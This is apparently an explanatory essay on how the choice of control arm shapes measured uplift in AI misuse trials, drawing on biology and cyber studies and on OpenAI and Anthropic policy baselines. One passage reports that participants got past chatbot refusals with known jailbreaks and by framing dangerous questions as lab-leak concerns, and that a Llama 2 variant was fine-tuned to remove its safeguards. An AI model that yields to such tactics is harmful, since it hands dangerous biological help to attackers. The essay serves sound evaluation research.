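# The control condition in AI uplift experiments

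## How the control condition determines measured uplift

Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. To measure it, researchers split participants into two groups and compare their performance. The AI arm gets the system under test, usually along with ordinary internet access. The control arm attempts the same task with whatever else the researchers allow.

The design comes from medicine, where a drug trial often has an obvious control, a placebo. AI experiments have no equivalent because people without the new system still have search engines, libraries, colleagues and, increasingly, other AI models. The researchers have to pick which of these the control arm may use, and their choice can make the same performance by the AI arm look like an eightfold gain or a barely visible one.

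AI developers, governments and independent research groups all run or fund these trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience running them and discusses 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Six of the studies dealt with biology, more than any other subject, and seven tried in some way to gauge how much an AI system could help an attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned a trial on hacking from the research organization RAND. RAND's report, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, says that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026 and that the trial examined how AI affects what attackers below expert level can do. Developers act on results like these. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang,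 Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's stricter safety designation for its model Claude Opus 4.

Misuse is hard to study more directly because researchers cannot recruit real attackers or let an attack run to its end to see whether it works. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the end-to-end risk is very hard to test, so her team and others rely on "snapshots" of parts of the path.

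Benchmarks are a cheaper measure, but they test the model alone on a fixed set of questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that biology benchmarks do not show whether a novice can get expert-level help from a model, or can then carry it out by hand in a laboratory. Even on written questions, the model's score is a poor guide to the user's. On one molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that a model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with access to several models scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the novices with AI did better, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone.

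### Random assignment and the counterfactual

If participants could choose their own group, the more technical and more motivated ones might well choose AI, and they might have done better anyway. Random assignment breaks that link. Chance decides who gets the AI system, so differences in skill, patience or prior knowledge even out between the arms on average, including differences nobody thought to measure. (In a small trial they may not even out very well.)

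Researchers use the control arm to estimate what participants who used the AI system would have achieved without it. They cannot observe this counterfactual directly, because nobody can attempt a task for the first time both with the system and without it. The baseline consists of the resources researchers give the control arm and the level of performance those resources allow.

The trial by Hong and colleagues used an internet-only control. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that model a virology workflow. Both arms could use Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and similar resources, but only the AI arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. To prevent contamination (AI use by control participants),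 the researchers blocked language models for the control arm on its laptops and on the network.

Randomization makes the two groups of people alike, but a properly randomized trial can still give the control arm resources unlike those a real attacker would have.

### The risk difference and the risk ratio

Researchers usually express uplift in one of two ways. Write p1 for the success rate of the AI arm and p0 for the success rate of the control arm. The risk difference is p1 − p0, in percentage points. The risk ratio is p1 / p0. ("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the outcome is often illness or death; here it means the proportion of people who succeed.)

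In a hypothetical experiment, the AI arm has internet search and a new model, and 40% of its members complete a difficult task. Four control arms attempt the same task without the new model.

| Control arm's resources (invented figures) | Control success rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 5% | 35 points | 8 | What do search and the new model together give someone who has neither? |
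| Internet search | 20% | 20 points | 2 | What does the new model add for someone who can already search? |
| Internet search and an earlier model | 32% | 8 points | 1.25 | What does the new model offer beyond its predecessor? |
| Internet search and a mentor | 35% | 5 points | 1.14 | How does the new model compare with a human teacher? |

The AI arm is the same in every row, yet one press release could correctly report an eightfold increase and another an increase of 14%. The four results do not contradict one another, because each p0 estimates a different counterfactual. Readers go wrong when they use one result to answer a different question, for instance by reading the first row as the marginal risk of the new model, meaning the risk it adds to what existing resources already make possible.

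Much of the spread in the ratios comes from arithmetic. The control success rate, p0, is the denominator, and the AI arm's success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 / p0. The largest possible ratio is 20 against the 5% control and about 2.9 against the mentor control. If no one in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

The difference in success rates equals p0 × (ratio − 1), where p0 is the control group's success rate. Doubling the success rate therefore adds one percentage point when 1% of controls succeed and 40 points when 40% do. Neither measure is the right one in general. Multiplying the difference by the number of attempts gives the expected number of additional successes, which is what someone worried about total harm would want to know. But a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is a difference of only 0.3 points, even though it means four successes per thousand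 attempts instead of one, and few people would call that small if the outcome were terrible enough. Readers can calculate either measure if a report gives both success rates.

Published results show that which of two tests has the larger uplift can depend on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on laboratory troubleshooting, Zhang and colleagues found mean scores of 5.1% for internet-only novices and 27.7% for novices with AI. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 10.4% and 41.3%. Uplift is larger on the Virology Capabilities Test when measured as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0), but larger on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test when measured as a difference (30.9 points against 22.6).

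Zhang and colleagues' headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, but the confidence interval they give is for an odds ratio. The accuracies they report, about 5% and over 17%, give a risk ratio nearer 3.4. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so success rates of 40% and 20% correspond to odds of 0.67 and 0.25. The odds ratio is then 2.7, while the risk ratio is 2. For any positive uplift, the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio, and readers tend to mistake it for the risk ratio.

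Rare success also makes a ratio unstable. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 controls (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. That is a difference of −1.4 points and a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data fit a model that cut success by three quarters, and they also fit one that more than doubled it. Had one fewer control participant finished, the ratio would have come out at 0.99. Compare the cell culture task, where success was common: 68.8% against 55.3%, a difference of 13.5 points but a ratio of only 1.25. (That result, too, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

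p0 depends on more than the control arm's resources. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the low completion rate in both arms likely reflects difficult tasks, a compressed timetable and inexperienced participants. Two trials can give their controls identical internet access and still report very different ratios because one set a harder task.

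### Adding AI to the control's resources, or replacing them

In the invented example, the comparison with the internet-only control best isolates the new model's effect. Both arms can search but only one has the model, so the 20-point difference is what the model adds. Comparing the AI arm with people who have neither changes two things at once, and 15 points of the resulting 35-point difference would have come from internet search without any AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a framework presented at a 2026 workshop on AI governance, calls the general problem a "non-equivalent control condition". It recommends keeping the arms identical except for AI access and justifying the choice of control, whether that is no tool, a dummy interface, an alternative tool or standard practice.

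Most trials on biological misuse give the treatment group AI in addition to what the controls have. Hong and colleagues used this design. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also used it, comparing OpenAI's o1 model plus the internet with the internet alone in a pilot too small for a statistically significant result. The design matches how people use these systems. The practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues observed that language models form a layer on top of many earlier tools rather than replacing a single one. One practitioner gave the example of coding assistants, since programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub's Copilot.

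When the control arm has a human mentor and the AI arm has AI instead, the experiment measures how well AI substitutes for the mentor. A difference of zero then means that the AI did as well as the mentor, not that it was useless. Stanford SCALE lists a trial from September 2026 in which AI tutoring produced learning gains statistically equivalent to those from expert human tutors. It also lists a trial from the same month in which students with an AI tutor gained 6.63 more points on a 55-point assessment than students in a holdout group. The trials involved different tutors and students, so their results are not directly comparable, but equivalence to an expert tutor is arguably the more impressive finding.

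Comparing a new model with an earlier one is also substitution, because one AI system replaces another. A small difference may mean that the new model is weak or that the old one was already strong.

Participants who are given AI in addition to other resources can also use it in place of them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI arm had everything the control arm had, but its members ran fewer internet searches. The trial therefore estimates the net effect of offering AI, which is whatever the models contributed minus whatever people lost by searching less. An arm with strictly more resources could even do worse, because people who trust a wrong answer may end up behind people who never received it. The models in this trial often produced incorrect sequences and reagents for the molecular cloning task, though Hong and colleagues do not show that these errors caused any participant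 to fail.

Measured uplift also depends on the resources both arms share. Zhang and colleagues found gains from AI on seven of their eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology exercise for which they gave both arms the key scientific paper. The controls scored 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%, which the researchers regard as statistically similar. They suspect that AI had less to help with because participants didn't have to find the right source themselves. This explanation is plausible but not established, because some models refused to answer on the same exercise and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

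### Naming the comparison

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents disagreement over what "uplift" means. A 2025 RAND paper uses the word for any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic uses the word in a similar sense without defining how to measure it. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and when it has, it meant a change in a model's performance from one version to the next, with no human participants. The term is still gaining new meanings. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses it for changes in benchmark results from a reference access condition, and says explicitly that it does not measure human capability.

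The framework favors the term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. The objection is reasonable, since the effect reported above was −1.4 points. But the older term remains in use, and it causes little confusion if the reader remembers that uplift can be zero or negative.

Their more useful proposal is a template sentence for reporting results, with slots for the population and task, the AI access condition, the effect size with its confidence interval, the human outcome, the counterfactual, the study period and the scope beyond which the finding needs more evidence. The main result of Hong and colleagues fits the template as follows: among 153 people with little laboratory experience, assignment to mid-2025 language models on top of ordinary internet resources changed completion of three core laboratory tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (risk ratio 0.79,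 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the same internet resources alone, over eight weeks; applying this to later models or to trained biologists requires more evidence.

An uplift figure loses a lot of information without the control group's success rate and resources. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table listing the key findings of earlier human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One row gives 2.53× for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70× for Claude Sonnet 4, and describes the design only as a controlled uplift trial with expert red-teaming. Another lists Zhang and colleagues' 4.16×, which is an odds ratio, as "accuracy uplift". A figure of 2.53× could describe a rise from 5% to 13% or from 30% to 76%, and the controls could have had a search engine or nothing.

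## Which comparison a safety decision needs

Suppose a developer tests a new model on novices. With web search and no AI, 10% of them complete a hard biology task. With the new model as well, 40% do. But 40% also managed it with last year's model, which attackers can still use. (The figures are invented.)

The new model adds 30 points or nothing, depending on the control arm. Someone has to decide which figure to base the release decision on, and collecting more trial data won't resolve that choice.

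### Three questions and their control arms

Governments and developers often want to know how much risk AI as a whole has added since before chatbots. Answering that question requires a control group without AI, which in practice means one with only the internet. This comparison gives 30 points in the example, and that is the figure to use when deciding whether biological help from AI needs safeguards at all.

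A company about to release one model may instead want to know how much that model adds to what attackers can get today. Attackers already have AI, so the control arm needs the best models available to them. In the example, this comparison gives an uplift of zero.

Another question is whether an attacker can now do something that used to be out of reach. Neither 30 nor zero can be used to answer this, because 10% of people managed the task with a search engine, so it was never out of reach. To show that AI has brought a task within reach, researchers need a control arm that almost never succeeds even with the best existing resources, and an AI arm in which some people do. Small trials can't show this well. If each control participant succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. With 76 controls, as in the laboratory trial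 by Hong and colleagues, a true success rate of almost 4% would be compatible with no successes. Few people would call a task out of reach if one attacker in 25 could do it, so researchers would need a far larger control arm or evidence from outside the trial.

### What marginal risk means

"Marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to that from existing resources, is a prominent term in the debate over open models. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, which are the learned numbers that make it up. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, summarizes a policy brief in which Bommasani, Kapoor and others invite readers to consider the marginal risk of open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies".

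A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. If last year's model was closed and the new one is open, the new model's marginal risk is zero compared with the closed model and 30 points compared with search. Two people who agree on every number can still disagree about the release because they mean different comparisons by "marginal risk".

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step framework. An analyst specifies the threat, then works out the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. The analyst next presents evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights, judges how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to characterize the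 marginal risk of open models compared with earlier technologies. They also found that some disagreements about misuse arose because earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

An uplift experiment provides only part of the evidence a safety decision needs. The control arm's success rate is evidence about existing risk, and the difference between the arms is evidence about marginal risk. Expected harm is roughly N × p × H, where N is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm from a success. A trial estimates the change in p, but it doesn't measure N, H or defenses. In the example, ten attempts would yield one success with search and four with the new model. If the model also led ten more people to try, there would be eight successes, and no trial with recruited volunteers could detect the doubling in N.

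### The argument for judging models by marginal risk

The case for basing decisions on marginal risk has four premises:

1. A developer should judge a release by the harm the release changes, not by all the harm the model could assist.
2. Existing resources already give attackers much of what the model would give them.
3. Researchers can measure the difference.
4. The existing resources will remain available whatever the developer decides.

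If all four hold, heavy safeguards on a model with little marginal risk cost legitimate users something and protect almost nobody.

The principle that a release should be judged only by what it changes is hard to reject outright. Without it, a library would have to close because one of its books might help a poisoner. But if five companies release equally capable models in the same week, each model adds nothing compared with the other four, even though the five together add 30 points. A series of small steps by one company can produce the same result. The principle therefore works for a single company's choice but fails as a rule for every company to follow. A regulator writing rules for the whole industry needs the comparison with a world before AI.

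Whether existing resources already provide most of the help depends on the task. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early skeptics held that language models couldn't give bad actors knowledge that search engines didn't already offer. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risk, answered that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesized answer and probably failing to assemble the pieces yourself. Zhang and colleagues' written virology tests support Götting, since novices with AI scored far above novices with search alone. Hong and colleagues' laboratory results favor the skeptics more, since the models made no significant difference to the main outcome, and Transformer notes that participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

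Lack of knowledge may not be what prevents attacks, though. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple dozen in history, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the barrier. If the barrier is a lack of motive, even a large uplift produces few extra attacks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries instead that attacks are rare because many people who have the motive lack the skill, and that AI would supply it. Control arms can't settle this because researchers can't recruit participants with the motive.

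The premise about measurement is weaker than a precise-looking risk difference suggests. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that misuse studies are feasible only if they restrict participants to particular pathways, and that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on the others. So although a large difference shows that the model helps with at least one task, a difference of zero shows only that it didn't help these participants with the task tested.

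Among existing resources, downloaded weights stay available because nobody can recall them. A closed model is much less certain to stay available, because the company running it can withdraw it or make it refuse more. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes two OpenAI models with the same weights but very different refusal rates. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released on October 30 to approved organizations only, refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of biological risk knowledge, while GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model, refused 29.2%. If the owner of last year's model tightened its refusals until attackers got nothing from it, the marginal risk of the new model in the example would rise from zero to 30 points, even though the new model had not changed.

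### How company policies state the baseline

All three questions appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI measures that assistance "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", a year before ChatGPT. This is the question about AI as a whole. After a model reaches High, the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards suffice. In doing so it also considers the risk from other developers' deployed models, so at this stage today's AI counts. (A separate clause allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, under strict conditions.)

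OpenAI reserves the Critical level for a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". A model can reach this level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, and a trial of that capability would need experts in both arms. A model can also reach it by completing the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. An uplift trial is unsuitable for testing that second capability because there are no human participants to randomize.

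The reference year also changes between subjects. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers with their own 2024 baseline. For hacking, it gives no year and refers to "existing bottlenecks". OpenAI's test for choosing which risks to track, which it says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed, mixes the present with 2021. A risk is "net new" if the outcome cannot *currently* be brought about at that scale, by that type of attacker or for that cost, using existing tools without frontier AI, but OpenAI's example of existing tools is those available as of 2021.

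OpenAI was still using this framework on September 1, 2026, when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. It may not use the framework for much longer, since a rewrite was under way in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It defines biological and chemical risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", but doesn't specify a baseline for those barriers. The tiers below that definition are more specific, but they use two different comparisons. Tier 1 covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and Tier 2 repeats the 2021 wording. Because search engines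 now include AI-written answers, a model could offer minimal advantage over a search engine in 2026 and meaningful assistance relative to the tools of 2021, which would place it in both tiers.

Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to May 2026. The 2023 version compared a model's help with what people could get without AI, and named search engines and textbooks as examples. A later version set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That wording is clearer about whom the model helps than about what the help is measured against. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift moderately resourced state programs. A trial for that threshold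 would need trained teams as controls, because the performance of novices with a search engine would not show what such a program could do without the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, also described the policy as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which is a limit on total risk. If a 40% success rate among novices is unacceptable, it is still unacceptable when last year's model had the same effect. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced reports that quantify risk across all of the company's deployed models, which is closer to measuring total risk than assessing each release separately would be. In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the threat it had in mind.

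### One model under each wording

The model from the opening example helps novices far more than search does, but no more than last year's model does. We assume that its help is enough for a novice to create a known threat.

| Wording | Comparison | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Tools available in 2021 | High, and so was last year's model |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | No ready precedent | Not Critical |
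| OpenAI, biology, Tier 1 | Public information or search engines, undated | Above Tier 1 if search excludes AI; unclear if it includes AI |
| OpenAI, general definition of the risk | "Lowering the barriers", starting point unstated | Unclear, since last year's model already lowered them |
| Anthropic's policy of 2023 | Search engines and textbooks | Over the threshold |
| Anthropic, people with basic technical backgrounds | Unstated in the threshold | Over it if the comparison is search; under it if the comparison is last year's model |
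| Marginal risk, as in the brief on open models | Closed models, or earlier technologies | Zero against a closed model as good as this one; large against search |

The undated wordings cause most of the problems, because a company that wanted to release the model and a critic could read them differently and both quote the policy accurately.

A High rating doesn't necessarily mean new work for the developer. OpenAI applies its framework to deployments that could reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. If the report for last year's model covers the new one, the company can keep the same safeguards. That seems sensible in the example, because the new model adds nothing to the help last year's model gave, but that help is still dangerous. Had OpenAI compared the model only with its predecessor, it could have concluded that the model needed no safeguards.

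### Choosing a fixed year

A fixed-year baseline is a comparison with the tools that existed in a stated year. Its advantage is that it doesn't change as models improve. One interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues of a "boiling frog" problem, in which a gradually shifting reference point hides a large change in what people can do. Using 2021 as the reference keeps that change visible.

Paskov and colleagues also point out that an outdated baseline no longer reflects realistic conditions. No attacker in 2026 has to choose between a new model and the tools of 2021. A baseline fixed to one year also stops distinguishing between models once they are good enough. A company learns something when the first model beats the 2021 baseline, but every later model of similar or greater ability beats it too, including one that helps twice as much. From then on, the company needs another measurement to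 decide whether a particular release matters.

A gap measured from 2021 can also contain more than AI. Say 7% of novices would have managed the task with 2021 tools, 10% manage it with today's web without AI, and 40% manage it with today's web and the new model. Then:

40 − 7 = (40 − 10) + (10 − 7) = 30 + 3

The model accounts for 30 of the 33 points. The other three come from other improvements, such as new papers or better instructional videos. An internet-only control run today leaves out those three points, so it suits a test of what AI has added but not of how much easier the task has become since 2021. OpenAI's phrase "counterfactual assistance" suggests the first question. The choice matters little while the contribution from other improvements is small, but that contribution grows every year, and testers can't easily estimate it because they can't give participants the web as it was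 in 2021.

The choice of baseline year is a policy decision. If OpenAI moved the date for biology from 2021 to 2024, chatbots as good as GPT-4 would become part of the baseline, and some of the help that now counts toward High would stop counting. A company could defend such a change as more realistic, but it would in effect raise the threshold, so readers of a rewritten framework should check the year first.

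### When the test and the policy use different comparisons

Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners want both the control arm and the wider reference point stated and aligned with the threshold used for the decision. Companies often don't do this, sometimes because they have no control arm.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on the model, each with a score set in advance that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Studies with people and work by outside experts come later and are optional. If the automated test results stay below the set scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the High threshold and end the evaluation. OpenAI can therefore judge how much the model helps people "relative to" 2021 tools without giving anyone those tools or a substitute.

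GPT-Rosalind-6 went through such tests. It scored 85.0% on the test of biological risk knowledge, above the 80% mark for High, with OpenAI counting each refusal as a correct answer to allow for ability that safety training might hide. Infobae reports that the model passed the marks on three of four evaluations and that OpenAI kept the model's High rating. The company cautioned that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm.

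To relate the 85% score to the written threshold, we would need to know what a novice can do with 2021 tools and how much of the model's ability a novice can extract. A score for the model alone provides neither. OpenAI acknowledges part of this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached it. OpenAI also says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. A High rating may therefore mean that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, rather than that it had measured the model doing so.

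Testing the model alone is a reasonable way to be cautious, and much cheaper than a trial. It assumes that a model that fails alone won't help a novice much. This is usually plausible, but Zhang and colleagues found that novices using several models outscored the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, so a low score doesn't quite guarantee that people will get little help from the model.

A trial with people can go wrong in a different way, by giving the control arm the wrong resources for the policy. Suppose OpenAI tested the example model against last year's model and found no difference. The example model is still High when measured against 2021 tools, so anyone who treated the result as clearance would have released it without the safeguards the policy requires. The reverse mistake is to find a 30-point difference against an internet-only control and announce that *this release* adds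 30 points of risk.

Even the definition of uplift can invite such mistakes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition that compares an AI model with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". Internet search was the status quo when chatbots were new, but the status quo now includes chatbots. A researcher using this definition therefore has to choose between comparing the model with current tools, including chatbots, and comparing it with internet search alone.

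*STREAM* is a proposed standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it mainly for tests of models alone, but two of its requirements would expose most mismatches. Under the standard, developers should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and either describe the human performance they compare the model with or explain why they chose another comparison. Readers often can't check for mismatches at present. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that readers of model reports may not be able to tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or completed an intensive planning exercise.

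Comparisons between models need the same care. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on a biology test run by SecureBio from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, the reason was that GPT-6 Astra was tested with web search on, while the other models in the comparison were tested without it.

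## Internet search as the control in desk-based studies

Participants in a desk-based study look things up, answer questions or write plans, but do no laboratory work. The control arm usually has internet access but no AI. Two early studies, both from 2023, had no such group, and critics said this made their results impossible to interpret.

### Two studies without a search-only group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes an exercise in an MIT class. Three groups of three or four people without a scientific background spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, pointed to published methods and suggested where a person without the skills might get help. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents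 widely accessible once scientists credibly identify such agents.

Nobody did the exercise with a search engine alone, and the students could also search on their own devices, so it isn't clear how much of the hour's progress came from the chatbots. Soice and colleagues say the published instructions are detailed enough that a chatbot hardly needs to walk anyone through them. They meant this as a warning, but it also suggests that a group without chatbots might have got quite far. They called the exercise qualitative and acknowledged that it had neither repeated prompts nor detailed records.

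The chatbots refused only occasionally. Two groups got around the refusals with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. The third group framed its questions as concerns about laboratory leaks and received no refusals.

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 with each other rather than with internet search. One was the ordinary chat model, and the other, nicknamed "Spicy", had been trained further to remove its safeguards. The researchers asked 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Each participant typed openly malicious requests into both models side by side and could also search the web.

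The ordinary version almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful. Since the two versions differed mainly in their willingness to answer, the comparison measures how much the safeguards blocked. The result would have been the same if everything Spicy provided had been on the first page of Google results.

No participant gathered enough information in the one to three hours available, though one came close. Where participants missed something important, the researchers asked Spicy about it themselves and found that it could answer. But they already knew what to ask, because they had worked out the possible routes beforehand from online resources and scientific publications. Their test shows what the model knew, but it is little evidence of what a novice would learn from the model and no evidence of what the same novice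 would have found by searching.

### The criticism and the replies

In the essay *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued against openly releasing the most capable models. 1a3orn argued that, apart from statements by Anthropic, the only evidence was a single experiment by Soice and colleagues, which had no control group.

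1a3orn proposed two tests for claims of this kind. The "Principle of Substitution" requires evidence that language models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, for example from the internet, textbooks or YouTube. The "Blocker Principle" requires evidence that missing information is what stops people from making biological weapons. A search-only control arm bears directly on the first test, but it can't settle the second because participants in a desk-based study never have to make anything.

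After experts spent more than 150 hours probing its models, Anthropic wrote that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor "relative to solely having internet access". 1a3orn asked whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online. Anthropic didn't say in its post, and without such a search the comparison rested on judgment.

Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) called it an open question whether the language models of the time taught dual-use topics, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, better than search engines did. Sandbrink thought that those models or later ones had the potential to, because a model can combine many sources, adjust its explanation to a beginner and bring up things the user didn't know to ask about.

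Gopal and colleagues expected the objection that the information was already online. Their paper argued that models help people quickly judge whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." It did not claim that the information was unattainable without them. After publication, a co-author posting on the forum LessWrong as "a g" accepted that the paper didn't really answer whether current open models were worse than internet search. The team had discussed a Google control before the event and decided against it. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, where several of the researchers worked, said they would be very excited to see a version of the study with a no-AI group. The employee also pointed out that people who work on biological risk often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish.

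The argument that ease matters is a good one. Under 1a3orn's test, a model's contribution doesn't count if another source can replace it "with only a little inconvenience". That may be fair for a trained biologist, but a novice may never assemble the pieces, as Götting replied to the early skeptics. The argument is also a reason to run an internet-search control. If both arms get the same amount of time, any convenience that matters will improve the results in the AI arm.

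Gopal and colleagues also replied that their main concern was future models. This reply is weaker. We might be able to predict how capable future models will become by extrapolating from the current one, as they proposed, but we can't predict how far those models will exceed search without estimating how current models compare with it.

### The first trials with an internet-only control

Two studies published in January 2024 included the missing control group. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI explained that earlier work, including the two MIT studies, had shown that models could share dangerous information, but not that they made it more accessible than the internet already did. OpenAI therefore adopted the principle that researchers should measure the risk from AI as an improvement over existing resources, which for the control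 arm meant the internet and whatever participants already knew.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) used the same comparison at RAND in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They tested models from the summer of 2023, before Gopal and colleagues published. The idea of an internet-only control was already in circulation, so the critics probably deserve less credit for it than the order of events might suggest. The dispute did show what happened when a study omitted that control.

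RAND had teams of three researchers play attackers planning a large-scale biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two each had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. They could use only English-language sources, and could not use the dark web or anything in print.

Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9, four of them for biological feasibility (B) and four for operational feasibility (O). RAND combined the two into a viability score using the geometric mean, √(B × O), which lowers the score of a plan that is weak in either area. One team with a model scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology. Its viability score was √(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37, compared with about 2.9 for an ordinary average.

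The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Teams with one of the models scored 0.12 points higher than the controls, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what these models could help with.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The control arm consisted of four plans. RAND's figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have been a noticeable improvement on plans that averaged 3.5. A single odd team could also move the result. One of the four control teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it received the lowest score of the four. Without that scenario, the difference between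 the arms grows from −0.22 to about −0.6. (RAND itself recommended using more teams in future.)

RAND also ran three extra teams, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest in the exercise. These were the teams most like the novices that people worry about. But RAND gave no similar team the internet alone, so there is no way to tell how the model affected their scores.

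OpenAI's trial was larger but much shorter. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each participant worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. They had five hours in total and took about 20 to 30 minutes per task.

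The controls could use search engines, online databases and articles. OpenAI told them that using generative AI, including the AI features that search engines had begun to add, would disqualify them. In the expert group, a proctor watched participants' screens and the organizers confiscated their phones.

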